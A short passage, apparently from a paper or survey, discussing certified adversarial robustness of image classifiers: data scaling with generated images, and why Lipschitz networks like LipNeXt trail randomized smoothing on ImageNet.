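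The rescaling argument shows that a suitable function exists, but not that a particular architecture can represent it or that training will find it. The approximation theorems partly answer the first concern. Better training methods, larger models and more data have all helped with the second. Brau and colleagues report that generated images added up to 8 points of certified accuracy in some cases, and that doubling the CIFAR-10 training set adds about 5%. At that rate, each further gain needs twice as much data as the last.

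These replies are convincing for CIFAR-10 at small radii, because LipNeXt reaches 92.7% clean accuracy there, but the criticism still holds on ImageNet. Smoothing certifies more ImageNet images at the smaller radius, so the radius alone cannot explain LipNeXt's lower accuracy. Some of the gap must come from the architecture, the training or the looseness of a single global constant.
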